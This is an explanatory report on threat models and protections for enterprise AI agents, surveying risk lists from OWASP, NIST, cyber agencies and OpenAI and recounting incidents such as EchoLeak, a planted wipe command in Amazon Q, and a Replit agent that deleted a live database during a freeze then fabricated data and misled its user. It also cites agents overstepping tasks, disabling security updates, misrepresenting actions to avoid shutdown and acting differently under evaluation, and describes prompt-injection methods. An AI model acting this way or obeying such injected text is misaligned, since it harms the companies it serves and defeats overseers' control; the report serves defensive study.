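# Security threat models and protections for enterprise AI agents

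## What is an enterprise AI agent, and what does its threat model describe?

An enterprise AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and takes actions inside a company's systems, with little or no human input at each step. Companies use them to process invoices, handle customer cases, write code and update records. The model is usually a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. The agent makes a plan, calls business software, checks the result and continues until it finishes the task or needs a person, whereas a chatbot built on the same model stops after returning an answer.

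In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked the public how to secure AI agents. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) defines an agent system as at least one generative model plus software that gives it tools for "a range of discretionary actions". This discretion makes agents hard to secure because they choose their own steps instead of following a path set by developers, as conventional programs do, so nobody can list their actions in advance. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports that commenters widely agreed that agents bring new threats, and that established principles of computer security still apply but need adapting.

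### The parts of an agent

The **model** takes in text and returns text, which can include a proposal to use a tool. It cannot access or change other systems by itself. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) gives the example that, without tools, the company's model Claude can read an expense receipt but cannot file it.

The **harness** is the software that connects the model to its instructions, context, tools and execution environment. *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026) lists four jobs for it: standing between the model's output and any outside action, tracking work across model calls, restricting which actions the model may select, and storing memory and recovery data outside the model. Anthropic uses the word more narrowly, for the model's instructions and guardrails. OpenAI's guide for security managers, *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), notes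 that a harness does not by itself isolate anything.

**Tools** are the functions and services an agent can call, such as a search, a database query or a payment. Many agents reach them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard under which **MCP servers** offer tools and data to AI applications. Developers were downloading its software kits more than 400 million times a month by July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). The MCP specification treats a tool's description of its own behaviour as untrusted unless it comes from a trusted server. The model uses these descriptions to pick its tools, and *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that it picks persuasively worded ones more often.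 The protocol cannot enforce its own security principles, so whoever builds the application is responsible for consent and access control.

**Memory** is text that an agent keeps from one session to the next, such as preferences, past results and working procedures. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined four open-source agents that store memory in ordinary text files and condense it when it grows too long. A tool error or a planted sentence can survive the condensing and steer the agent later.

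**Credentials** are the keys, passwords and tokens that identify the agent to other systems. The **execution environment** is the laptop, server or container where the agent's code runs. The files and network connections available there limit what the agent can reach, and a sandbox or a restriction on outgoing traffic can limit it further.

### One request and the boundaries it crosses

A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parts of a system that are trusted to different degrees. A supplier's invoice that arrives by email follows the same sequence that Pirch and colleagues trace through a typical agent.

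| Step | What happens | Trust boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Arrival | A gateway receives the email and checks whether this sender may reach the agent | Outside world to company |
| 2. Assembly | The harness joins the company's instructions, memory, tool descriptions and the email into one text, the context | Text from people with authority meets text from people without it |
| 3. Model call | The context goes to the model, often on a provider's servers | Company to model provider |
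| 4. Proposal | The model returns a tool call, such as a payment, and the harness decides whether to run it | Proposed action to real action |
| 5. Execution | The tool, perhaps on another firm's MCP server, presents a credential to the payment system | Agent to business system |
| 6. Result | The harness adds the tool's answer to the context and calls the model again | Outside text enters the context once more |
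| 7. Close | The agent reports back and may write to memory | This task to later tasks |

The gateway can verify who sent a message but not whether its content is trustworthy. During assembly, all four agents in the study by Pirch and colleagues put trusted and untrusted text into one shared context, which nearly removes the boundary between them. In many such agents, the model, tools, memory and file access also run with the same level of trust, so a boundary shown on the diagram may not be enforced. The four agents were general-purpose assistants running on users' own machines, which the researchers chose because they expose the broadest attack surface. Managed products often have stricter boundaries, but data still crosses them at the same points.

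### The lapsing subscription

OpenAI illustrates the problem of authority with an invoice workflow carried out by an employee, a conventional program and an agent. All three can process an approved invoice. In the example, the workflow depends on a document-signing service whose subscription is about to lapse.

The employee recognises the subscription renewal as a new commitment and refers it to someone else. The program stops because none of its rules covers a renewal. The agent may correctly infer that renewing the subscription would help it process the invoices, and try to pay. If the vendor is on the approved list and the amount is under the limit, the payment passes every technical check.

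Yet a renewal is a contract with legal consequences, and nobody asked the agent to enter into one. The payment system can check only whether this account may send this sum to this vendor, not whether the agent may bind the company to another year of service. A valid credential and a successful payment are therefore weak evidence that the company authorised the deal.

OpenAI's remedy is to limit the agent's authority to its assigned task and to require independent approval for any new commitment. Someone must then describe the task precisely enough for a machine to distinguish a renewal from a bill. A payment system would probably stop the renewal if it required a matching purchase order, but not if it checked only the vendor and amount. The employee in the example is also somewhat idealised, since people too approve renewals without checking them carefully.

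### Prompt injection

The subscription example involves no attacker. When there is one, the best-known route is prompt injection, which is text that gets a model to follow instructions from someone who has no right to give them. In a direct injection, the user enters the hostile text, either because they are hostile or because someone has tricked them into pasting it. In an indirect injection, the text is in content that the agent reads while working, such as an email or a web page. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruitment system that scores CVs. A candidate with no access to the system hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model does.

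Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep commands and data apart so that the database engine never treats data as a command. A language model has no such separation. It receives one stream of tokens (word fragments) and predicts the next one. David C therefore thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection.

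Harnesses do label the stream, marking which passages come from the company, the user or a tool. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested whether these labels determine how the model represents the text internally. The researchers trained simple classifiers on a model's internal states, using identical text under different labels so that the classifiers could learn only the label's effect. They then applied the classifiers to a short conversation with an open-weight OpenAI model. Passages written in the style of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning with an average probability of 85% under the correct labels, 83% with no labels and 85% under a label marking them as user input, so the label made almost no difference. In a separate set of 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion of style with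 role was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

Labels, separators and written warnings are still worth having, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that they do not create a hard security boundary. Training a model to respect them makes a successful attack less likely, but the model still receives all its input through one channel.

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that a second channel would not be enough. It describes an email that asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The right response depends on whether that factual claim is true. An agent that ignores all such claims will refuse genuine refunds, and one that accepts them all will pay out on false ones. The paper argues informally from this example that no fixed rule can block every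 attack of this kind without also blocking some legitimate work. The argument assumes that the agent has no independent evidence when it decides. If the agent can check the approval in a record that the sender cannot alter, the dilemma largely goes away, though the company must then keep and protect that record.

### Confused deputies and least privilege

David C recommends thinking of an injected agent as a confused deputy, an older idea in computer security. A confused deputy is a program that has high privileges and is tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable", so the designer has to assume that it will sometimes be confused and limit the consequences.

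The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe how this might happen in a company. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at launch. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and can then do anything the agent can, including changing contracts and approving payments. The attack takes longer to discover because the logs record these actions as the work of a trusted agent.

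The standard defense is least privilege, the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task needs. A calendar assistant that can read everyone's meetings breaks this rule if it serves one person. Least privilege limits what an attacker can obtain from a confused agent, but it helps less in the case of the lapsing subscription, because the invoice agent must be able to make payments to do its job.

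### Harm without an attacker

An agent can do damage even when nobody has tampered with it. NIST separates uncompromised models whose behaviour is still a threat from models attacked through the data they encounter and models with deliberately planted backdoors. The five countries' agencies give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime that turns off security updates because they require restarts. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides the risks slightly differently, into misuse by the user, misbehaviour by the model and attack from outside. In the company's experience, better models make fewer plain mistakes but are also better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

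An experiment by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian shows that an AI agent can often overstep a user's request without being deceived. The user asked an email assistant only to read and summarise messages, but the messages invited a reply. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B replied in 49.8% of cases when the message claimed no special authority and in 54.0% when it falsely claimed some, so the false claim added only about four percentage points. The model dates from 2024, and newer ones may well do better.

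The distinction affects which protections can work. If an agent renews a subscription on its own initiative, a filter for hostile text won't catch it because there is no hostile text to detect. A payment system that requires approval for new commitments would block the unapproved renewal, whatever prompted it.

### What a threat model contains

A threat model describes what needs protection, who or what could harm it, by which paths, and what limits the harm. For an agent, OpenAI says the threat model should connect the authorised task, the inputs that can influence the agent and the authority the agent can exercise, and should name the controls and an accountable owner for each serious effect. It should also record which changes, such as a new tool, require a fresh review.

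A threat model also has to include its assumptions, so that readers can dispute them. Pirch and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the agent's source code and default settings and can reach it through messages, files, websites or add-ons, but who has no direct access to the machine it runs on. They treat the agent's language model as completely untrusted, assume the initial pairing of user and agent is secure, and leave the web management page out of scope.

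OpenAI points to established methods for finding threats, including Microsoft's STRIDE, which sorts threats into spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. An analyst goes through a system's components and data flows and asks which of the six could occur at each.

OpenAI adds three quick measures for comparing deployments:

- The **reachable surface** is the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can reach.
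- The **effective blast radius** is the harm still possible after all enforced controls have acted.
- The **maximum completed effect** is the most consequential outcome the agent can produce before someone or something else must make an independent decision.

An agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies has a broad reachable surface, since it reads sensitive records and prepares outgoing messages. If a person must approve each message, that limits what the agent can send, but the agent has still read the records, and the data could still leave by other permitted routes. The maximum completed effect needs care because a limit on each action does not limit the total. If the invoice agent can make fifty payments of up to $5,000 each before anyone looks, its maximum completed effect is $250,000. OpenAI attaches no scale to any of the three measures, so a team can use them to compare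 two designs but not to calculate a score.

### Enforced controls, advisory checks and reference architectures

The blast radius depends on which controls are enforced. An enforced control is a limit applied outside the model that holds whatever the model outputs. For example, a payment system can reject sums over a threshold, or a network can block unapproved destinations. An advisory check is an instruction, filter or reviewing model that may influence or flag an action but can err. Guardrails written in an agent's instruction files are advisory, because only the model applies them and later text can override them. Anthropic treats training and classifiers similarly, because they shape an agent's tendencies, while limits on its environment determine what it can do. OpenAI holds that an advisory check should never be the only protection against an effect that must not happen automatically.

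Human approval does not fit neatly on either side. The harness or the business system can enforce the pause, but a person then makes the decision and can get it wrong.

Vendors combine these parts in reference architectures, published designs that show how to assemble and secure a type of system. Every such design includes a threat model, even if unwritten, because its designers must decide which components to trust and who runs them. If the model provider operates the harness, OpenAI assigns the provider much of the work of securing the service and separating customers. The customer still decides who may invoke the agent, which data it may access and when it must wait for approval.

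## What do researchers, agencies and vendors say can go wrong?

A company writing a threat model for an agent can start from published lists of what can go wrong. Between December 2025 and August 2026, a community of security practitioners, a US standards body, six cyber agencies and OpenAI each published one. The lists overlap a good deal, but they differ in purpose and method, and sometimes use one term for two different things.

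### The OWASP Top 10

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is an online community, led by a non-profit foundation, that offers free security guidance. Security teams have long used its top ten lists for other kinds of software as a baseline. In December 2025 it released the Top 10 for Agentic Applications. OWASP (2025) says the list took more than a year and had over 100 contributors, including researchers, companies that use agents and companies that sell them. The list's three leaders, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), also name a review board with members from NIST, the Alan Turing Institute, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Cisco.

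Some of the firms that helped to identify these risks also sell protection against them. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here*, for instance, matches entries on the list to features of the company's own product. This does not make the entries wrong, but the list reflects which risks a group of experts, some with a commercial stake, consider most serious, not how often each one occurs.

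The definitions below follow Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*. Members of Microsoft's red team, who attack the company's AI systems to find weaknesses, helped review the list.

1. Agent goal hijack. An attacker redirects the agent's goals or plans with injected instructions or poisoned content. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe a phishing email that persuades an agent monitoring an inbox to download malware.
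2. Tool misuse and exploitation. The agent uses a legitimate tool harmfully, because of an unsafe combination of tools, an ambiguous instruction or a manipulated result. An agent that can look up customers and can also send email might send the customer list to an outsider, though each tool worked as its makers intended.
3. Identity and privilege abuse. Someone exploits authority that the agent has inherited or received from others. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an agent that installs software patches can write to any file on the company's devices. An employee outside the IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs at the same time, and the agent deletes them.
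4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities. An attacker tampers with a third-party agent, tool, plugin, registry or update channel. The agencies warn of "squatting", where someone offers a malicious tool under a name close to that of a legitimate one and a company connects the wrong one.
5. Unexpected code execution. Code that the agent writes or runs does something nobody intended, and may escape the environment meant to contain it. In an example from OpenAI, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and text in the code repository tells the agent to install an unapproved software package and disable a security test.
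6. Memory and context poisoning. Someone corrupts what the agent stores or retrieves, and this distorts its later reasoning and actions. An invoice agent might save a false note that a supplier has changed banks and then, a month later, pay the wrong account.
7. Insecure inter-agent communication. Weak checks on messages between agents let someone forge, intercept or alter them. If a payment agent acts on approvals from another agent, an attacker who resends an old approval may trigger a second payment.
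8. Cascading failures. One fault spreads through agents, tools and workflows. The agencies imagine a small coordination flaw that makes a group of agents replan and hand tasks back and forth until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then produce invented results, which others accept as true.
9. Human–agent trust exploitation. People trust the agent too readily, and so approve something unsafe or give away sensitive information. A manager might approve a transfer because the agent's explanation is confident and well written.
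10. Rogue agents. An agent drifts from its intended purpose, or an attacker compromises it, and it does harm outside its scope. The agencies mention agents that misrepresent their actions to avoid a shutdown.

Memory poisoning means planting false or hostile content in anything that an agent keeps or looks up, so that it influences later work. This includes saved notes and the document collections that many harnesses search for passages to add to the context (retrieval-augmented generation). Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* adds that the effects can appear in other sessions or other agents. The content often gets in through prompt injection. An ordinary injection acts during the task in which the agent reads the text, but a poisoned memory can act much later and on a different user's request. If an email poisons the memory and this later causes a wrong payment,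 a filter that scans incoming mail on the day of the payment will find nothing. OpenAI advises companies to isolate and review stored context and to make sure that it cannot silently redirect a sensitive action.

The ten entries overlap. The false bank details would count as goal hijack when the email arrives, memory poisoning when the agent saves the note, and tool misuse when it sends the money. Two analysts could file the same incident under different entries, so any count of incidents per entry is hard to interpret.

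The evidence for the entries is also uneven. Sotiropoulos and colleagues present all ten as problems early adopters have experienced, but they name incidents for only six. The other four are identity and privilege abuse, inter-agent communication, cascading failures and misplaced human trust. These may still be common, since a manager's misplaced trust, for example, leaves little trace in a log, but readers can't tell from the announcement.

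### Five categories from six agencies

OWASP mostly sorts risks by how an attack or failure happens, while the six agencies' May 2026 guidance sorts them by where in a deployment the weakness lies.

**Privilege risks** concern what an agent can access and how it proves its identity. An agent may have more access than its job requires, or an attacker may steal a key that several agents share and use it to act under a trusted name.

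**Design and configuration risks** come from how a system is built and set up. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a company whose agent sorts customer support tickets and retrieves account details. The company adds a scheduling component from another firm without reviewing its privileges, and grants it broad access at start-up. When an attacker compromises the component, the agent keeps relying on saved permission decisions instead of checking each request. The attacker then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds, because the company has not separated its agents properly.

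**Behaviour risks** cover agents that act in unexpected ways. An agent may find a loophole in its goal, as one did when it turned off security updates to maximise uptime. It may also misread an ambiguous task, hide a vulnerability instead of reporting it, or behave differently when it appears to be under evaluation. The agencies also put manipulation by attackers, including prompt injection, in this category.

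**Structural risks** arise from the connections between agents, tools and the outside world. Tools can send instructions back to the model, a single error can spread, and an agentic system gathers so much sensitive data in one place that it becomes an attractive target.

**Accountability risks** make it hard to establish what caused an action. Suppose one agent plans a payment, another retrieves the records, a third sends the money, and the payment turns out to be wrong. Each agent made part of the decision, and each may have its own log. The logs can also be very long and repetitive, which makes useful entries harder to find. The agencies also include factual errors in this category, because a model that lacks an answer may invent a plausible one without any sign that it is invented.

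The OWASP list has no separate entry for lack of accountability, perhaps because it prolongs harm more than it causes it. It is still a separate problem for a company, because even if an agent's permissions are perfectly limited, its owner could be unable to explain a wrong payment to an auditor.

The categories overlap. The agencies treat the patching agent that deleted the firewall logs as a behaviour risk, although it did what the employee asked. The harm depended on the agent's broad write access and its failure to check whether the employee had the right to ask, which looks more like a privilege problem. A company that read the case as bad behaviour might try to train or instruct the agent better, but removing its access to the logs would do more good.

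The term "rogue agent" also has different meanings in the two lists. In the OWASP list, it covers both agents that drift by themselves and agents that attackers compromise. In the agencies' guidance, it mainly means a compromised agent that spreads false information or malicious plans to others, and agents that go wrong by themselves come under behaviour.

### The procurement agent, step by step

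The agencies illustrate privilege risks with the procurement agent, a confused deputy that an attacker reaches through a minor tool. The scenario is a series of ordinary decisions, most of them made before any attacker appears.

One risk arises when an organisation puts an agent in charge of both procurement approvals and messages to vendors, gives it broad access to reduce friction, and reviews its permissions only once, at launch. That review would be enough only if the agent's work and surroundings stayed the same.

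Over time, other agents come to rely on a procurement agent's outputs and trust its actions without checking them, even if nobody approved this. Other parts of the company then treat the agent's opinion as proof of approval, but the organisation's only permission review took place before this change.

The attacker then compromises a tool that seems low-risk when judged only by its function, such as looking up a delivery date. The tool's position in the workflow matters more, because its output goes to an agent that can approve payments. The attacker can use the agent's privileges without triggering an alert, because the agent has permission for everything it appears to do. Investigators who read the logs have little reason to look at the tool.

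The agencies are unclear about how the attacker uses the agent's privileges. They write that the attacker inherits them through the tool, and also that the attacker exploits them by sending the agent crafted requests, but these are different attacks. If the agent hands its credential to the tool, the attacker can use it directly without deceiving the model. If the tool never receives a credential, the attacker can only return text and hope that the agent acts on it. A task-scoped credential, which is short-lived and valid for a single task and resource, would limit the damage in the first attack. It would do less against deception, because the agent would be presenting a valid credential for a payment that is part of its job. In that case, the payment system would need to check the request against a purchase order or approval that the agent cannot alter.

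Separating duties would help against both. The agencies recommend using different agents for different functions, with strict controls where one agent hands work to another. The agent that writes to vendors then doesn't have to be the one that approves their payments. But this fails if the second agent trusts the first without checking, as the other agents in the scenario do.

### The request from NIST and the industry's answers

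NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used a narrower scope in its January 2026 request for information. It set aside weaknesses that agents share with other software, such as faulty login mechanisms, and concentrated on risks that come from having a machine-learning model inside the system. It divided these risks into three classes. The first is hostile data, which includes corrupted training data and prompt injection during use. The second is backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone has deliberately planted in a model. The third is uncompromised models that still threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems, for example by satisfying the wording of a goal while defeating its purpose.

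The request covered only agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves. It excluded ordinary chatbots and the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks. The classes vary somewhat between documents. In a shorter summary of the same request, NIST moves corrupted training data from the class for hostile data to one for insecure models. A company that buys its model from a provider may find it more practical to divide the threats by what it can inspect. It can examine the emails its agent reads, but it will rarely see the model's training data.

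More than 930 organisations and individuals responded by the March deadline, Cybersecurity Dive reported. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), a review for the Technology Policy Institute think tank in Washington, counts over 80 of the comments as substantive. According to NIST's own analysis, NIST AI 800-5 (Riggs and colleagues), respondents agreed that the threats are new and widely saw security concerns as a barrier to adopting agents. They also wanted the government to offer implementation guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards.

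Wallsten and Oh Lam found that most filers put indirect prompt injection first among the threats, and that the most common position, shared by Amazon and Microsoft, was to extend NIST's existing frameworks rather than build a new one. Perplexity and CrowdStrike were among those who argued that at least one deterministic control, a fixed rule that gives the same answer every time, must sit outside the model. Okta and Twilio asked for agents to have their own digital identities, and Google asked for benchmarks specific to agents. Docusign described a million-dollar contract renewal that goes through without a checkpoint, and joined ServiceNow and Intuit in asking for more human oversight when the stakes are higher.

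Many of these requests match what the filer sells. Okta's business is identity management, and Docusign's is signing contracts. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, pressed for virtual machines over containers, a lighter form of isolation in which programs share the core of the host's operating system. Its technical point is valid regardless of who makes it, but NIST's choice could still favour some firms. Wallsten and Oh Lam think this risk is greatest in agent identity, where several filers promote their own designs. The design NIST adopted would become the default for everyone else. They doubt that a voluntary standard would stay voluntary for long, because courts, insurers and government buyers tend to treat such standards as the measure of reasonable care.

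The software trade group BSA warned that agents' unpredictable behaviour makes them difficult to govern with rule-based controls, according to Cybersecurity Dive. That seems to contradict the filers who want a deterministic layer. CCIA (2026), a trade association for computer and communications companies, asks for both kinds of defence and compares them to a car's brakes and its driver. BSA's warning and the call for a deterministic layer conflict less if the rules apply to the effects of an agent's actions. Nobody can write a rule for every path an agent might take to a payment, but a rule that blocks any payment without a matching purchase order covers them all. The rule does not establish whether the purchase order made sense, so a company still needs some form of judgement.

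Filers also differed on how detailed standards and guidance should be. The technology trade group TechNet preferred standards that set outcomes and leave the design to companies, as aviation regulators have done. Two banking associations also opposed a single prescribed method, but asked for reference material on how banks' agents should deal safely with counterparties. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) focused more on research, including tests of prompt injection in highly realistic production environments and repeatable ways to measure agents' reliability. ACT, an association of app developers, warned that guidance written with the largest cloud companies in mind could shut out small firms.

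### OpenAI's test list and MITRE ATLAS

OpenAI's August 2026 guide for security managers lists eight attack and failure classes, each with a condition for the company to test, which makes it the most directly usable of the lists. Six correspond closely to OWASP entries: prompt injection, tool misuse and excessive agency, identity and delegation abuse, supply-chain compromise, context and memory poisoning, and runaway or cascading execution. For prompt injection, a company should confirm that untrusted content cannot authorise a sensitive action. For runaway execution, it should confirm that limits on how long an agent can run and how much it can delegate are enforced.

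The other two classes have no direct counterpart among OWASP's ten entries. Sensitive-data disclosure means that protected information leaves an approved boundary. OWASP treats this as a result of other entries, such as goal hijack, but a separate class is useful because data can also leak through a permitted route without a hijack. Control and audit tampering means weakening the safeguards or the evidence, as when the patching agent deletes the logs. OpenAI, in turn, has no separate class for unexpected code execution, messages between agents, misplaced human trust or rogue agents. It calls its categories illustrative, and a company that used them as a complete checklist could overlook the risk that an approver believes whatever the agent writes.

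For more detail on attackers, OpenAI refers readers to MITRE ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems), a public catalogue of the ways attackers target AI. MITRE is a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government. The catalogue helps defenders describe an attack in shared terms and check whether they could detect each stage. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend ATLAS for threat modelling, but caution that it and OWASP's separate list for language models concentrate on flaws in the models and may miss attacks unique to agents. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network asked NIST to support an extension of ATLAS and a public database of AI vulnerabilities like the one for ordinary software.

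The 2026 *Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey*, an academic paper which warned that labels in a prompt are not a hard security boundary, organises vulnerabilities by stage of the model's life and layer of the application. This helps identify which team can fix a given flaw, a question the shorter lists don't answer. A company can quickly change its own harness, but it has to wait for the model's developer to fix a flaw from training.

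### Which risks the lists share

The table compares the four lists that cover agents specifically. An entry marked "not separate" may still come up elsewhere in the same document.

| Risk | OWASP | Six agencies | NIST request | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile content that redirects the agent | Goal hijack | Behaviour | Hostile data | Prompt injection |
| Compromised components | Supply chain | Design; structural | The model only | Supply chain |
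| Stolen or excessive authority | Identity and privilege | Privilege | Outside the three classes | Identity and delegation |
| Failures that spread | Cascading failures | Structural | Not separate | Runaway execution |
| Poisoned memory | Memory and context | Not separate | Not separate | Context and memory |
| Misplaced human trust | Trust exploitation | Not separate | Not separate | Not separate |
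| Lost or altered evidence | Not separate | Accountability | Not separate | Control and audit tampering |
| Misbehaviour without an attacker | Yes, in rogue agents | Yes, in behaviour | Yes, a class of its own | Yes, in excessive agency |

All four lists include hostile content, compromised components in some form, and misbehaviour without an attacker. Their agreement on hostile content carries some weight because they were compiled by different methods. They are not independent, though, since NIST and Microsoft staff helped review the OWASP list, and both the agencies and OpenAI cite it. Only OWASP gives misplaced human trust its own entry, which is a notable gap in the other lists because many designs depend on a person to approve the dangerous step.

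The last row departs most from older practice. Security teams have usually looked for an intruder or a broken rule, and an agent acting by itself with valid permissions may involve neither. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that the definitions of an incident in US federal law and guidance do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm. Researchers at Princeton treated the same problem as one of reliability and argued that critical infrastructure needs agents that work correctly 99.9% to 99.999% of the time. Even with no attacker involved, an agent at the lower figure that processes 10,000 invoices a month would get about ten wrong.

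ATLAS fits this kind of harm less well because it catalogues attackers' techniques, and an agent can err without an attacker. A company that relied on ATLAS alone could prepare thoroughly for prompt injection but have no plan for errors like the subscription renewal.

In October 2026, NIST published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, a voluntary document written with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. It defines a "control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an adversary directed, and which compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The document is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable systems, but NIST says it may also apply to companies that deploy them. An agent that renewed the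 lapsing subscription on its own initiative would probably cause a control incident if the contract was large enough to be significant, because the definition covers implicit limits on the scope of the agent's task. Paying a false invoice on instructions in a hostile email would not count, because an adversary directed the payment.

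## What has gone wrong in real deployments?

The public record contains few attacks on agents in everyday use. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026), which drew on 23 experts from universities and industry, contrasts the large academic literature on attacks against AI with the relatively few documented incidents in operation. It cites studies in which attackers overwhelmingly preferred phishing, stolen passwords and tampered software, which are cheaper and more reliable than attacks designed around a particular model.

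A flaw demonstrated by researchers shows that harm is possible, whereas a loss shows that someone exploited a flaw or that an agent caused harm unprompted. Security guides and news stories often treat the two as the same sort of evidence. Three of the five cases below involved confirmed harm. In a separate incident in July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation left their isolated environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but this happened in a laboratory test with reduced safeguards, not an enterprise deployment.

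### EchoLeak and other flaws

In 2025, researchers found a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and documents. An outsider could send an employee one email containing hidden instructions. If Copilot later retrieved that email to answer a question, it could send data out of the employee's environment without the employee clicking on anything. The design relied on Copilot treating retrieved text only as information. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers.

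Cycode, which sells software for finding security flaws in code, begins its guide to the OWASP list by describing EchoLeak as if an email had really taken corporate data. Later in the guide, Cycode says that nobody has confirmed an attack outside research. It also gives the flaw's severity score, 9.3 out of 10, which rates how bad an attack would be, not whether one took place.

EchoLeak has an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. Pustozerova and colleagues list others that affect agents, including one in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, and one in Copilot Studio, which companies use to build their own agents.

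Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q Developer, has had similar flaws. AWS (2025), Amazon's cloud division, acknowledged that the assistant could run certain everyday commands without asking the developer, so an attacker might misuse them through hostile text in a file. The designers had assumed these commands were harmless enough to need no permission. In July 2025 AWS released two updates that make the assistant ask first. A year later, AWS disclosed in *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) that the software behind the assistant did not properly enforce a trust boundary. If a developer opened a malicious project and agreed to trust it when asked, commands in its configuration files could run automatically.

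The remedy for the 2025 flaws was to ask a person for approval, but in the 2026 flaw the person had already answered such a request. A developer who opens several unfamiliar projects a day will probably get used to saying yes. Cycode says of approvals in general that the agent often writes the summary the approver reads, so the approver should see the raw action instead.

### An attack that failed to run

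In July 2025, an attacker obtained an access token and used it to add malicious code to the public repository for the Amazon Q Developer assistant's extension to Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor (AWS, 2025). AWS's release process then automatically included the code in version 1.84.0 of the extension.

According to Cycode, the token had wider permissions than it should have, and the planted text told the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. The assistant can use the command-line tools that manage a developer's Amazon cloud account, so it could have tried to do this. But the attacker had made a syntax error. AWS inspected the code and concluded that it never ran properly and changed nothing in customers' environments. AWS replaced the credentials, removed the code and released version 1.85.0.

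The failed assumption was that everything in the official repository came from someone authorized to put it there. A filter that screens incoming emails and web pages for hostile instructions would have helped little, because these instructions arrived inside the product. Once the release had gone out, the attacker's own mistake, not a safeguard, prevented damage, so we cannot tell from this case whether the assistant would have obeyed the instructions.

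Accounts of this attack usually mention that the extension had more than 950,000 installations. This is an upper limit on how many copies the attacker might have reached, because it includes copies whose users never installed version 1.84.0. According to AWS, no customers lost data.

### A deleted database

Cycode reports that in 2025 a coding agent from Replit, whose service writes and runs software for its users, deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. No attacker was involved. The deletion happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the system, and the agent had explicit instructions not to make changes. It then fabricated data and gave misleading answers about whether the records could be recovered.

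The agent's access allowed it to delete production data, which a live service depends on. To prevent this, the people in charge relied on an instruction, which is only an advisory check. A read-only database credential during the freeze would have blocked the deletion whatever the model did. Cycode recommends strictly separating agents that develop software from production systems and automatically halting any agent whose behaviour departs from the normal pattern.

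Cycode calls the agent's false answers "cover-up behavior", which implies a motive. The agent may have had something like one, but a language model can also give a confident, wrong answer about a backup because it has no information about the backup. In either case, the person trying to recover the data should check the database and its backups directly rather than rely on the agent's account of its mistake.

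The deletion would count as a control incident under the definition NIST published a year later, because nobody ordered it and it violated the freeze.

### Vercel and the connected app

Vercel, which hosts web applications and makes tools for building them, disclosed on 19 April 2026 that an intruder had entered some of its internal systems. Vercel (2026) traces the breach to Context.ai, an outside AI tool that one of its employees used. SiliconANGLE's *Developer tooling provider Vercel discloses breach that exposed some users’ data* (2026) describes Context.ai as a cloud platform that automates business tasks with AI.

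The tool connected to the employee's Google work account through OAuth, a standard that lets people give an app access to an account without sharing their password. The app receives a token, and anyone who steals the token gets the same access. Trend Micro, a security company, says the breach began around February 2026, when malware infected Context.ai. From there the intruder took over the employee's Google account, reached Vercel's systems and read settings that customers had stored there.

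These settings are called environment variables, and programs read them when they run. Many contain passwords and keys. Vercel let customers mark a variable as sensitive, which prevented anyone from reading it back later, and the intruder got only variables without that mark. Vercel calls these variables "non-sensitive", but it told customers to treat the keys, tokens and database passwords among them as potentially exposed. The label meant only that the customer had not marked the variable as sensitive, which Vercel's design had relied on customers to do.

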